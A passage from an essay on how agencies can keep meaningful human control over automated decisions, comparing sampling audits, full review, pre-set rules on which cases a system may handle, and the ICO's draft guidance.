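Correcting the 60 errors found in the sample would still leave nearly 20,000 people with a wrong decision. But AI errors often share a cause. If half of them came from misreading one form, the agency could fix the fault and rerun the affected cases, which would leave about 10,000 wrong decisions. The careful reviewer from the benefits example, who catches 70% of errors and makes 0.5% of right answers wrong, would leave 10,900 after checking every case, and the hasty reviewer would leave 33,600.

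Sampling therefore works best when errors are repeated and reversible. It does little for someone whose case went wrong for an unusual reason, and nothing for someone killed by a mistaken strike before the audit. An agency could have people review every decision that would do serious harm if wrong, and a sample of the rest. If refusals made up a tenth of the million decisions, reviewing each refusal for ten minutes would take about ten people.

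People can also exercise control by deciding in advance which cases the system may handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car unable to cope safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane. Similarly, Illinois lets a bot process only SNAP reports in which nothing has changed. A narrow rule like this is easy to apply and inspect, but somebody has to check that difficult cases aren't being processed as simple ones.

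Under the ICO's draft guidance, setting rules and checking samples would not count as meaningful human involvement in each decision. A British agency that relied on them would have to treat its decisions as automated and provide the required safeguards. That seems a reasonable trade-off, because people would at least know that no official had looked at their case and could ask for one to review it.

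Rules and samples still depend on staff who can recognise a wrong answer. Kevin Walsh, who leads work on IT and cybersecurity at the Government Accountability Office, said at the same event that the government lacks the oversight and ability to truly understand what the technology is doing. An agency that replaces 100 reviewers with two auditors saves a lot of money, but the people available to fill those two jobs, now and in the future, may never have decided a claim themselves.
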